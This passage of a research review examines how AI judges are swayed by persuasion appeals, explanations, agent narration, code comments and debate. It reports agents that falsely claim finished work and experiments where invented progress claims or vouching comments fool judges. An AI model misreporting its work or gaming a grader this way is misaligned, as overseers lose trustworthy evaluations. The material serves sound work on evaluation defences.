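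Appeals worked better in pairs. The most effective of the 21 possible pairs, a consistency appeal and an identity appeal, raised Qwen 2.5 14B's scores by an average of 7.8%, from 3.5 to 3.8. Separately, the consistency appeal raised them by about 2.4% and the identity appeal by about 1.5%.

### Side-by-side comparisons

Many evaluations ask a judge to pick the better of two answers instead of scoring them one at a time. Hwang and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 14B compare two solutions, A and B, to each of 100 questions, once in each order. Without appeals, A won 36% of the comparisons, B won 41%, and 23% were ties. When the team added a consistency appeal to A, A won 42%, B won 40.5%, and ties fell to 17.5%. With a majority appeal instead, A gained five points over the original result, B gained one, and ties fell by six. The appeals seem to have turned ties into wins for A more often than they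 reversed preferences for B, although the totals don't show what happened to individual pairs.

*Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) found a much stronger version of this pattern. It compared answers stated flatly with answers that began with a hedge such as "I think", using GPT-4o mini as a judge with a reference answer to check against. In a pilot based on five questions, the judge accepted 95% of correct flat answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones, which looked like a heavy penalty for hedging.

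The pilot was small, with about 20 correct answers in each style, so the gap came from roughly seven answers. It covered English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). The researchers read through the errors and found that some of the Hindi hedges were unnatural or ambiguous, so the judge could have misread them. They rewrote the sentences and expanded the set to 320 questions and 5,120 answers. The penalty for hedging then disappeared, with the judge accepting 99.84% of the correct flat answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones.

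The judge still preferred confident wording when it compared two answers side by side, but this preference almost never led it to choose a wrong answer over a correct one. When both answers were correct, it chose the confident one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and called the other four ties. When the hedged answer was correct and the confident one was wrong, it chose the wrong answer in only two of 1,280 cases.

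This judge could compare each short factual answer with the reference, which is much easier than grading a mathematical solution. An unhedged answer looks more like the reference, so the judge may have been rewarding a matching format. The experiment used only one judge, so the result may not generalise. But if the pattern is common, a developer who trains a model on pairwise verdicts would reward it for dropping hedges whenever two answers were equally correct.

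The failed pilot also shows a risk in experiments of this kind. The researchers thought they had changed only the speaker's confidence, but in some sentences they also changed how easy the answer was to understand. *Can You Trick the Grader?* used only five handwritten versions of each appeal, so some of the measured differences between appeals could come from the particular wording.

### Explanations attached to right and wrong answers

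An explanation, unlike an appeal to authority, gives grounds for thinking a solution is right, so a judge has good reason to read it. Cai and colleagues built a benchmark called JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation) to measure how explanations affect a judge's verdicts. Unlike the mathematics experiment, it includes right answers as well as wrong ones and a baseline with no explanation.

The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini got 84 right and 96 wrong. Each of the 14 judges saw the image, the question and the answer, but no reference answer. It labelled the answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The researchers counted the last two labels as acceptance.

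GPT-5.4 mini also wrote the explanations. Each answer got a plain justification and the chain of thought the model had produced with it. The model also rewrote that chain of thought using each of the 41 persuasion techniques, once with access to the image and once without, which gave 82 persuasive texts per question.

There were also two controls, vacuous text (generic filler) and mismatched text (a real chain of thought from a different question of the same type).

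| Text attached to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive rewrite | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Vacuous text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched text | 74.5% | 54.0% |

When a judge rejects fewer wrong answers because a justification is attached, Cai and colleagues call it "plausibility capture". The worst-affected judge, Qwen3-VL-2B, rejected 66.7% of wrong answers when they appeared alone and 27.1% when they came with a plain justification.

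The effect doesn't depend on one model's writing style. Rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.4 points when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the plain justifications and by 12.7 when GPT-5.4 mini did, and largely the same judges were swayed most. The effect also doesn't seem to be limited to images. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) studied judgements of whether answers are factually correct, and Cai and colleagues cite it as evidence that fluent reasoning can mislead even strong judges.

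An explanation may sway judges more when it is in the same response as the answer, as it normally is in a chatbot's output. In most of these tests, the judge saw the two in separate fields, but Cai and colleagues also tested six open models with them merged into a single response. On a scale from 0 to 1, a plain justification raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.14 when the fields were separate and by 0.23 when they were merged.

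### More lenient or less discerning?

The explanations reduced rejections of both right and wrong answers. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, offers measures of how far a judge's threshold for accepting an answer moved and whether its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones also changed.

Suppose the judge scores each answer by how well supported it seems and accepts every answer that scores above a threshold. The scores of wrong answers follow a bell curve, and the scores of right answers follow a second bell curve of the same width, centred higher. The judge's discriminability, d′, is the distance between the two centres. Its decision criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them. Both are measured in standard deviations of the curves. A d′ of zero means that the judge can't distinguish right answers from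 wrong ones, and a lower c means that it is more lenient.

Experimenters can't see the impressions, but they can work out both numbers from the rejection rates:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so z(50%) is 0. About 16% lies more than one standard deviation below the centre, so z(16%) is about −1.

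Without explanations, the judges rejected an average of 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones. The corresponding positions are −0.19 and −0.73, so

d′ = −0.19 − (−0.73) = 0.54

c = ½ × (−0.19 − 0.73) = −0.46.

With a chain of thought, the rates are 28.6% and 11.7%, and the positions are −0.57 and −1.19:

d′ = −0.57 − (−1.19) = 0.62

c = ½ × (−0.57 − 1.19) = −0.88.

The criterion (c) fell by 0.42, while discriminability (d′) rose slightly, by 0.08. Greater leniency alone accounts for almost all of the change in verdicts. If d′ had stayed at 0.54 and only c had fallen, to −0.88, the judge would have rejected about 27% of wrong answers and 12.5% of right ones, close to the 28.6% and 11.7% that Cai and colleagues observed.

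Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge separately and then averaged them, so their figures differ slightly. A chain of thought lowered the criterion by 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.56), which means the judges became more lenient. Discriminability rose by 0.09, but its interval runs from a fall of 0.10 to a rise of 0.31, so the experiment is too small to show whether the judges also became slightly more or less discerning.

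Before they saw any explanation, the judges weren't very good at telling right answers from wrong ones. A judge with a d′ of 0.54 and a neutral threshold would be right only about 61% of the time on an even mix of the two. These judges were also already lenient, with a negative criterion.

#### How accuracy hides the change

On the 180 questions, the average judge without explanations rejects about 41 wrong answers and accepts about 64 right ones, so 105 of its verdicts (58%) are correct. With a chain of thought attached to each answer, it rejects only 27 or 28 wrong answers but accepts about 74 right ones, so just under 102 verdicts (56%) are correct. Accuracy falls by only two points because the judge accepts 10 more right answers while missing 13 more wrong ones. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate with explanations even though the share of wrong answers it rejected fell by 8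 to 10 points.

The effect on accuracy also depends on the mix of answers. Suppose the average rejection rates stayed the same. If only 10% of the answers were wrong, adding a chain of thought would raise accuracy from 73% to 82%, because most of the answers the judge newly accepted would be right. If 90% were wrong, accuracy would fall from 46% to 35%. A developer who tested a judge on a strong model's answers, most of which were right, might conclude that explanations helped the judge, then use it on harder questions where more answers were wrong and explanations made it much less accurate.

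Explanations distort benchmark scores more than they reduce judges' accuracy. GPT-5.4 mini answered 47% of the questions correctly, but an evaluator who scored it by the share of its answers that the average judge accepted would give it about 67% without explanations and 79% with chains of thought.

### What in the text moves the judge

The control texts rule out a simple explanation based on length or format. Vacuous text made judges slightly stricter than no text, raising the criterion by 0.08. Mismatched text made every judge much stricter, raising the average criterion by 0.95, and judges rejected more than half of the right answers.

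This suggests that judges respond to whether the text supports the answer. They noticed when an explanation belonged to another question and counted that against an answer that might well be right. They were much worse at noticing when an explanation supported the answer but didn't match the image. A judge that checked only the answer against the image would have ignored both kinds of explanation.

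The judges used the images. When the researchers replaced them with blank ones for 11 judges, discriminability fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation type. But visual evidence can also mislead. On a separate set of 120 questions about objects in everyday scenes, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers on their own and 57.5% with a plain justification. The figure fell to 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, even though the box showed only where that object was, not whether it was the right one.

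The amount of persuasive rhetoric in the explanations made no measurable difference to how often judges rejected wrong answers. Three language models rated how much rhetoric each of the 41 techniques had added, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the correlation between these ratings and the fall in rejections was 0.00. Threats added the most rhetoric and lowered rejections by 15.2 points, while a technique that only added information had the least and lowered them by 14.4. The most effective techniques also differed between judges, so a policy model had no reliable ranking to exploit.

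The range of rhetoric was narrow, however. The techniques' average ratings ran from about 1.8 to 3.0, compared with 1.5 for plain justifications, so the experiment didn't test texts that were mostly rhetoric. The persuasive versions also kept the evidence from the original chain of thought. The result therefore shows only that adding some rhetoric to a supporting explanation achieves little.

The two experiments used different baselines, which helps to reconcile their results. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, even the baseline solution included a full written argument, and the appeals added only a few percent to its score. Cai and colleagues compared answers with and without an argument and found a much larger effect. The argument itself may partly explain why the mathematics judges gave wrong solutions 3.5 out of 5, but Hwang and colleagues never showed them a bare answer, so their data can't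 confirm this.

### Judges that know the answer, and judges that don't yield

A judge might rely on an explanation only when it can't answer the question itself. To test this, Cai and colleagues made a set of 70 easy questions and had GPT-5.4 mini write a deliberately wrong answer to each, with supporting reasoning. On their own, the judges answered 93% of the questions correctly on average. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers shown without explanations and about 77% of those shown with persuasive explanations.

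The fall of about seven points is roughly half of that on the main set, so knowing the answer seems to help, but it doesn't fully protect a judge. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all of these questions correctly, yet its rejection rate for wrong answers still fell 6 points when it read the explanations. Even without explanations, the average judge accepted 16% of the wrong answers to questions that it could nearly always answer. Producing the right answer and using it to check another answer appear to be separate abilities, at least for judges that give an immediate verdict. The judge's existing belief about an answer also matters in debates between models.

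Two judges rejected more wrong answers on the main set when they had explanations to read, but for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of wrong answers rejected rose from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7%. Any added text made it slightly stricter, whether or not the text supported the answer. Its criterion rose by about 0.12 with a plain justification, a chain of thought or a persuasive rewrite, and by almost the same amount with vacuous text.

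GPT-5.6 Luna was a weak judge to begin with. It rejected only 28.1% of wrong answers on its own, and between 34.4% and 39.3% when text was attached. Its d′, a measure of how well it tells right answers from wrong ones, rose by 0.50 with a plain justification. But d′ also rose by 0.29 with vacuous text, which contains no evidence, so the content of the explanations can't account for the whole gain. On the set about everyday scenes, plain justifications lowered Luna's rejection rate for wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8%.

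Explanations hardly changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate for wrong answers on either set or on the easy questions. This doesn't show that the most capable models are immune, because Gemini 3 Flash answered more of the main questions correctly than Pro did, and explanations still lowered Flash's rejection rate by 8 to 10 points. The researchers set every commercial model to its lowest available level of reasoning, which was higher for Pro than for the others. Pro's resistance might come from its ability, the extra reasoning or something else in its training.

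### Instructions that are meant to protect the judge

The easiest defence is to warn the judge. Hwang and colleagues told Qwen 2.5 14B to disregard persuasion attempts and grade only the solution. On the one benchmark where they tested this, the warning weakened the consistency and pity appeals but had little effect on the identity and reciprocity appeals. They also asked the judge to reason before giving a score, which tended to increase the bias. The judge often repeated the appeal in its reasoning and used it to justify a higher mark.

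Cai and colleagues tried five instructions on ten judges. The table gives the average results for persuasive explanations that the writing model wrote with access to the image.

| What the judge received | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| The same, told to accept answers cautiously | 30.4% | 14.3% |
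| The same, told to work out its own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The same, warned that the explanation may bias it | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The same, warned that the explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| The same, told to summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

The paper reports that the two best instructions increased rejection of wrong answers by 25% and 13%, which are relative gains. The explanations had lowered the rejection rate by 15.8 percentage points. The instruction to be cautious recovered 6.0 of those points, and the instruction to work out an answer first recovered 3.1. The two warnings about the problem recovered less than one point each.

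Most of the benefit of the caution instruction came from two judges, Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B. Each one's rejection rate for wrong answers rose by about 22 points, to above its rate without explanations. The other eight judges gained an average of two points, and two of them got slightly worse. A developer therefore can't assume that an instruction that works on one judge will work on another.

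The instruction to be cautious mainly made the judges stricter. Applying the formulas to the averages in the table gives a criterion of −0.95 without the instruction and −0.79 with it, while discriminability hardly changes, from 0.52 to 0.55. Judges that saw no explanation had a criterion of −0.50, so the instruction undid only part of the shift that the explanations caused. It also made judges who saw explanations reject more right answers, though still fewer than judges rejected without explanations.

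A developer could instead raise the threshold directly and accept only answers that the judge labels "definitely correct". In JUPE, judges gave that label to 41% of wrong answers that came with a plain justification, which is lower than the 58% of wrong answers they accepted under the normal threshold when given no explanation. But the stricter rule would also reject every right answer labelled "probably correct", and it wouldn't make the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

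Asking the judge to reason first worked no better for images than for mathematics. Cai and colleagues tested this on six open models with the four-label scale, converting the labels to ratings between 0 and 1. A plain justification raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.12 when the judges reasoned first and by 0.14 when they didn't. But reasoning also raised the ratings of wrong answers that had no explanation. Wrong answers with a justification therefore averaged 0.73 when the judges reasoned first, compared with 0.70 when they gave an immediate verdict.

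None of these instructions gives the judge new evidence. The judge in Datta and Baitalik's experiment had a reference answer, and its verdicts on single answers were 99.8% correct whether or not the answer was hedged. But hedging is a much milder test than 80 to 100 words of argument for a wrong answer, and the other two experiments didn't give their judges a reference answer. So the three experiments don't show whether a judge that has the right answer would still be persuaded by a good explanation of a wrong one.

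## Experiments on judges that read an agent's account of its own work

A judge that marks an agent's work has to decide whether a long series of clicks, commands and edits achieved what the user asked for, which is harder than checking the single statement in a short answer. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that an attempt can run to hundreds of steps, and the deciding evidence may be one screenshot in the middle. The judge may never see that screenshot if it receives only the last few, and has to find it among many irrelevant ones if it receives them all.

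The agent's narration is far easier for a judge to use than screenshots from the browser. The agent writes what it is doing and why at each step, so the judge can follow the whole attempt by reading text. But the agent can word that text as it likes, and it has much less control over what the screenshots show.

### Agents that report success after failing

Agents write misleading reports even when nobody asks them to. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and used the logs to check which files each agent had opened. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, although all the files would have fitted in the model's context window. The agent claimed a complete review in 409 of those 774 runs and didn't mention the gap in another 213, so 80.4% of the incomplete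 reviews were misleading. A language model sorted the reports into these categories, but it was given the list of unopened files.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, includes a similar comparison. The record of the work contradicted nine of the builders' final reports, and all nine claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The theory of cheap talk would predict this pattern, since an agent that wants approval has little reason to falsely admit failure.

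Judges are poor at spotting false claims of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied simulated customer-service agents whose results a program could check in a database. In 45 to 48% of failures on airline and retail tasks, the agent told the customer that it had done what they asked. Advani gave five judge models a mix of these false successes and real ones. No judge's AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one, exceeded 0.65 under any of five prompts. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges' completion scores were 0.27 to 0.36 higher for attempts whose text contained words associated with completion, whether or not the task had succeeded.

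That comparison is between different attempts, so the confidently worded ones may also have differed in other ways that misled the judges. Removing the closing message didn't raise any judge above 0.65 either.

### Changing only the narration

*Gaming the Judge* starts with a case study of two web agents, both built on GPT-5 mini, that attempted the same 50 tasks. One agent had instructions to report problems plainly, and the other had instructions to write with confidence and play problems down. The two completed nearly the same share of tasks, but one judge, GLM-4.1V, overrated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 percentage points, and another, GPT-4o, overrated it by 22.9.

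An instruction about reasoning style can also change what an agent clicks, so the team then ran a controlled version of the experiment. They collected 800 attempts at 659 web tasks, including shopping, booking and filling in forms. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the reasoning at each step, using only what the agent could have known at that point, and the team left the actions and screenshots unchanged. Nine judges evaluated the original and rewritten versions.

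Some rewrites changed only the presentation, making the agent sound either confident or slow and careful. Others added misleading content by claiming progress that hadn't happened, blaming website faults that hadn't occurred, or reinterpreting the task so that the agent's actions seemed to fit it.

Confident wording raised false acceptance by 5 to 10 points, and a show of careful deliberation had less effect. False claims of progress raised it by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Judges with stronger visual reasoning, such as o4-mini and GPT-5 mini, were less affected. Judges with similar accuracy on the original attempts differed widely once the narration changed, so that accuracy was a poor predictor of how well a judge would resist.

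#### What "up to 90%" means

The paper's abstract gives the increase in false acceptance as "up to 90%". This is a relative increase, but it is easy to misread as the share of failures accepted. The table below shows three of the reported results, with each final rate calculated by adding the increase to the original rate.

| Judge | Type of rewrite | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | Rise in points | Relative rise |
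|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | False progress | 29.2% | 56.5% | 27.3 | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Website blamed | 15.6% | 23.4% | 7.8 | 50% |
| o4-mini | Website blamed | 6.4% | 13.9% | 7.5 | 117% |

Judging by the published error rates, 360 of the 800 attempts had failed. GPT-4o accepted about 105 of these with the original reasoning and about 203 with the false claims of progress, so its errors nearly doubled. o4-mini's errors more than doubled, from about 23 to about 50, but only because it made so few to begin with. Even with the false claims, it made fewer than half as many errors as GPT-4o did with the original reasoning.

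The labels are a weaker point. Benchmark annotations determined whether 300 of the attempts had succeeded, but GPT-5 labelled the other 500. One person checked 50 tasks and agreed with GPT-5 on all of them. GPT-5 mini, which had one of the lowest error rates as a judge, is closely related to GPT-5 and may share some of its mistakes.

Difficulty reading screenshots explains only part of the effect. When the team replaced the screenshots with written captions, false claims of progress still raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate by 17.5 points. The judge now had both the page description and the agent's claims as text, and it still often accepted the claims.

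### False claims and framings

In the hotel search from the same study, the record contradicts the rewritten reasoning. A judge that compared the reported date with the logged click would reject the attempt, no matter how confident the reasoning sounded.

The agent might write that a delay in loading the page was minor, or that a broad search was a sensible way to begin. Such remarks mainly suggest how much weight to give a fact, so a judge can ignore them but can't refute them by checking the screenshots.

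The rewrites that misled judges most were also the ones they could most easily have checked. A claim that the search results are now on the screen would be strong evidence of progress if true, so a judge that accepts it without looking has good reason to raise its estimate. A confident tone is much weaker evidence. False claims therefore have a large effect mainly because judges don't check them, and a judge that compared each claim with the record could avoid much of that effect.

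This remedy doesn't work for some factual claims. An agent that blames a slow website may be lying, but a screenshot taken after the page has loaded won't show how long it took to load. The study's examples include judges that accepted such an excuse and counted a submitted contact form as success, although the task was unfinished.

Reinterpreting the task calls for a different defence, because the agent may describe its actions truthfully while changing the standard the judge applies to them. Rosset and colleagues found that when a model writes the marking criteria and scores the attempt in a single step, it tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did. Their system writes the criteria from the user's request alone, before it looks at the attempt.

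### Warnings, rubrics and more computation

*Gaming the Judge* tested several defences that don't require retraining the judge. Judges were warned that the agent's reasoning might be wrong and told to base the verdict on actions and screenshots. This cut the rise caused by false claims of progress from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 points for both o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Pixtral 12B, the judge with the highest original error rate, improved only from 36 to 32 points.

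Warnings helped these judges more than they helped the image judges of Cai and colleagues, which recovered less than one point. This may be because a judge of a web agent can often settle a claim from the next screenshot, while the image judges often couldn't answer the question themselves. But the experiments used different models and warnings, so this explanation is only plausible.

The team also tested having the judge list key points from the task and check them one by one. This rubric helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning did.

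Extra computation brought smaller gains. When the agent's account contained false claims of progress, taking a majority vote of 32 GPT-4o verdicts instead of four reduced the relative rise in false acceptance from nearly 93% to about 84%. Given GPT-4o's original error rate, eight times the computation reduced the rise from about 27 percentage points to between 24 and 25. Raising Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens helped more, cutting the relative rise from roughly 36% to 22%.

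These defences also made judges miss real successes. Adding the strong warning or removing the agent's reasoning from the judge's input lowered the share of wrongly reversed verdicts by up to 30 to 40% in relative terms, but it also lowered the share of successful attempts that judges accepted by 10 to 20 percentage points. With about 440 successful attempts in the set, that would mean rejecting 44 to 88 more of them. The researchers conclude that the defences mostly make judges stricter and do little to help them tell real progress from invented progress.

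### Comments in code

Programmers can describe their code in comments, which the computer ignores. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether comments and other irrelevant features affect judges of code. It used 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each problem. The researchers removed the original comments and then made six kinds of change, none of which affected what the program did. Four added comments that vouched for the code, credited it to an expert, credited it to a beginner or misdescribed the task. The other two replaced the variable names with random letters or added an unused function.

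The comment that vouched for the code had the strongest effect in the program's favour. The table averages the published results for C++, Python, Java and JavaScript.

| Judge | Wrong programs accepted, no comment | Wrong programs accepted, with comment | Correct programs accepted, no comment | Correct programs accepted, with comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 51% | 86% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34% | 44% | 79% | 88% |
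| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 37% | 65% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21% | 44% | 52% | 80% |

As with explanations of images, almost all of the change was in leniency. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's discriminability, calculated from these rates, was about 1.2 with and without the comment, and its overall accuracy stayed at 72%.

The comment that misdescribed the task made judges reject more programs, both correct and incorrect. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct programs fell by about 25 points. Such a comment would not help a policy model whose program is correct, but the result shows that a judge may compare the program with the comment instead of the task. Larger models were more vulnerable to this comment. Averaged over correct and incorrect programs, it changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points and GPT-4o mini's by 16.1, with a similar gap between the large and small Llama models.

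A change to a program can affect the judge's verdict even if it contains no claim. Random variable names of two or more letters made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient towards Python programs, and the effect grew with the length of the names. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across judges, but adding eight raised the share of wrong Python programs that Gemini accepted from 36.5% to 53%. The eight functions made the programs about five times as long, so the increase may come from the known preference of language-model judges for longer text.

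Moon and colleagues then prompted Gemini to write test cases before giving a verdict, which should make it judge programs more by their behaviour and less by their appearance. The average effect of the six changes fell from 8.4 points to 4.1 on wrong programs and from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. The vouching comment still raised acceptance of wrong programs by about 7 points and of correct ones by about 8.

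The tests also made the judge less accurate. When the programs had no comment, its average accuracy dropped from 71.6% to 66.75%. It accepted 64% of correct Python programs, down from 80%, and 30% of wrong ones, down from 36.5%. Part of this change was greater strictness, but discriminability, the judge's ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones, also fell from about 1.2 to 0.9. A language model that works through test cases in text can make mistakes about a program's output, which running the program would avoid.

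### Judges that gather their own evidence

Rosset and colleagues tried to make a judge use the evidence it already had more thoroughly. Their system, the Universal Verifier, compares every screenshot with every marking criterion and selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It scores the attempt with and without the screenshots to expose discrepancies, and where a screenshot conflicts with the agent's claim, the screenshot takes precedence. The researchers compared the system with an earlier judge from the WebVoyager benchmark on 140 human-labelled attempts.

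| Judge | Failed attempts accepted | Successful attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager judge with GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% |

With a stronger model, the old judge accepted far fewer failures but rejected nearly twice as many successes. The new design did better on both measures with the same model. The researchers had used these 140 attempts to develop the system, so the 1% figure probably makes it look more accurate than it is. On 106 attempts labelled by outside annotators, the Universal Verifier accepted 8% of failures and rejected 31% of successes.

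A judge can also look beyond the record. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that inspects the computer after the agent has finished, for example by opening a file to see whether an edit was saved. It labels each piece of evidence as "attested", such as a file or database record, or "asserted", such as the agent's own message that it has finished. The verifier can use an asserted claim to decide where to look, but it can't mark a requirement as met on that claim alone. Because this distinction is built into the system's rules, it doesn't depend on the judge following a warning.

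On Android tasks, the verifier accepted 7.7% of failed attempts, compared with 15.4% for a judge that read the record in a single pass. It also accepted 87.9% of successes, compared with 69.7%, so it was not just stricter. On desktop tasks, it halved false acceptance from 27.9% to 13.9% but accepted slightly fewer successes. Across three test environments, it rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion. It gave no verdict on 18 to 30% of attempts, which the researchers counted as rejections. An operator would have to send those attempts to a person or discard them.

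Neither system was tested on narration that someone had rewritten to mislead it. Judges with access to evidence also don't always follow it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools for running code, querying databases and inspecting files, then added a false note, attributed to an expert reviewer, that stated the opposite of the judge's earlier verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. In 67% of one Claude model's harmful reversals and 75% of another's, the model investigated properly and stated the right conclusion in its own words, then reversed it to agree with the note.

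An agent can't normally write a note in a reviewer's name, so these figures don't measure how far its own narration would sway such a judge. The note had about half as much effect when the researchers placed it among the agent's messages instead of in the judge's instructions. On four of the five sets of tasks, it was more effective at getting judges to condemn good work than to approve bad work. A one-line warning reduced harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced helpful reversals, in which the note corrected a judge that was wrong, from 30% to 12%.

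## Experiments in which models argue assigned sides before a judge

In most of the experiments so far, the judge heard from only one side. Irving and colleagues argue that in a debate, an opponent will point out that side's mistakes. To test this, researchers tell models which answers to defend and then measure how often a judge picks the correct one. Because the researchers assign the answers, they can also check whether a model argues better when its answer is correct.

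In the simplest version, consultancy, one model argues for one answer and often takes questions from the judge. Suppose each question has one right and one wrong candidate answer, and the consultant defends the right answer to 50 questions and the wrong answer to another 50. A judge that always believes the consultant gets 50 questions right. A judge that believes it 80% of the time, whether its answer is right or wrong, also gets 50 right, 40 where the consultant defends the right answer and 10 where it defends the wrong one. A more persuasive consultant therefore improves the judge's accuracy only if its extra skill helps right answers more than wrong ones.

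In a debate, two copies of a model defend conflicting answers, so the debaters are equally skilled. If judges pick the right answer more often after a debate than before it, that is probably because the right answer was easier to defend.

Assigning sides can make consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. In open consultancy, where the model chooses which answer to defend, it might be right 90% of the time, and so would a judge that always accepted its answer. Assigned consultancy is closer to the case that worries developers most, in which a model deliberately seeks approval for a wrong answer.

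### When only the debaters can read the text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) set questions about a text that the debaters could read but the judge could not. They made the debaters more persuasive by optimising their arguments during the debate, without training the models. They then used judges whose preferences had played no part in the optimisation, so the debaters couldn't win just by exploiting one judge's quirks.

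| Judge | Accuracy without arguments | Accuracy after debates between the most persuasive models |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 76% |
| People without expert knowledge | 60% | 88% |

Judges were also more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and their accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, likewise found that judges became more accurate when models were trained to win debates, but not when consultants were trained to persuade.

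*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, judges made many of their errors because human consultants obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the same text can supply that evidence.

The judge in these experiments can't read the text, though, so any accurate detail from either debater gives it new information. Later researchers asked whether debate still helps a judge that can already see everything the debaters see.

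### When everyone has the same information

Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 on mathematics, code, logic and questions about images, with weak judges and stronger debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy in these tests than in the hidden-text experiments. Debate also didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky and colleagues add that the advantage shrinks even on reading questions once the judge can see the passage. So some of the earlier gain came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from the judge getting better at checking claims.

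A possible remedy is to make the opponent a better critic. Gould and colleagues (2026) used best-of-N, which generates several versions of a text and keeps the best one, as a low-compute substitute for training debaters. Rounds of criticism made judges more accurate, but optimising the critic added little, according to the summary in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

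Elasky and colleagues asked when an untrained critic helps a judge, and they did not assign sides. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether to agree with the solution and explained why. A weaker judge from the same model family then ruled on the solution. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

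The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge that gives the same verdict every time. If 60 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything has 60% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.375, because it never identifies a wrong one.

A companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics problems, which gave eight combinations of task and models.

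| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solution only | Solution and proposer's defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
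| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The team counts five of the eight combinations as successes for debate because debate beat consultancy. But on mathematics, consultancy was worse than showing judges the solution alone. The proposer's defence lowered all three judges' scores by 7 to 11 points, and the researchers found from the transcripts that these defences led judges into false agreement. For gpt-oss, the full debate only returned the judge's score to its level with the solution alone. Compared with the solution alone, debate clearly helped in four combinations.

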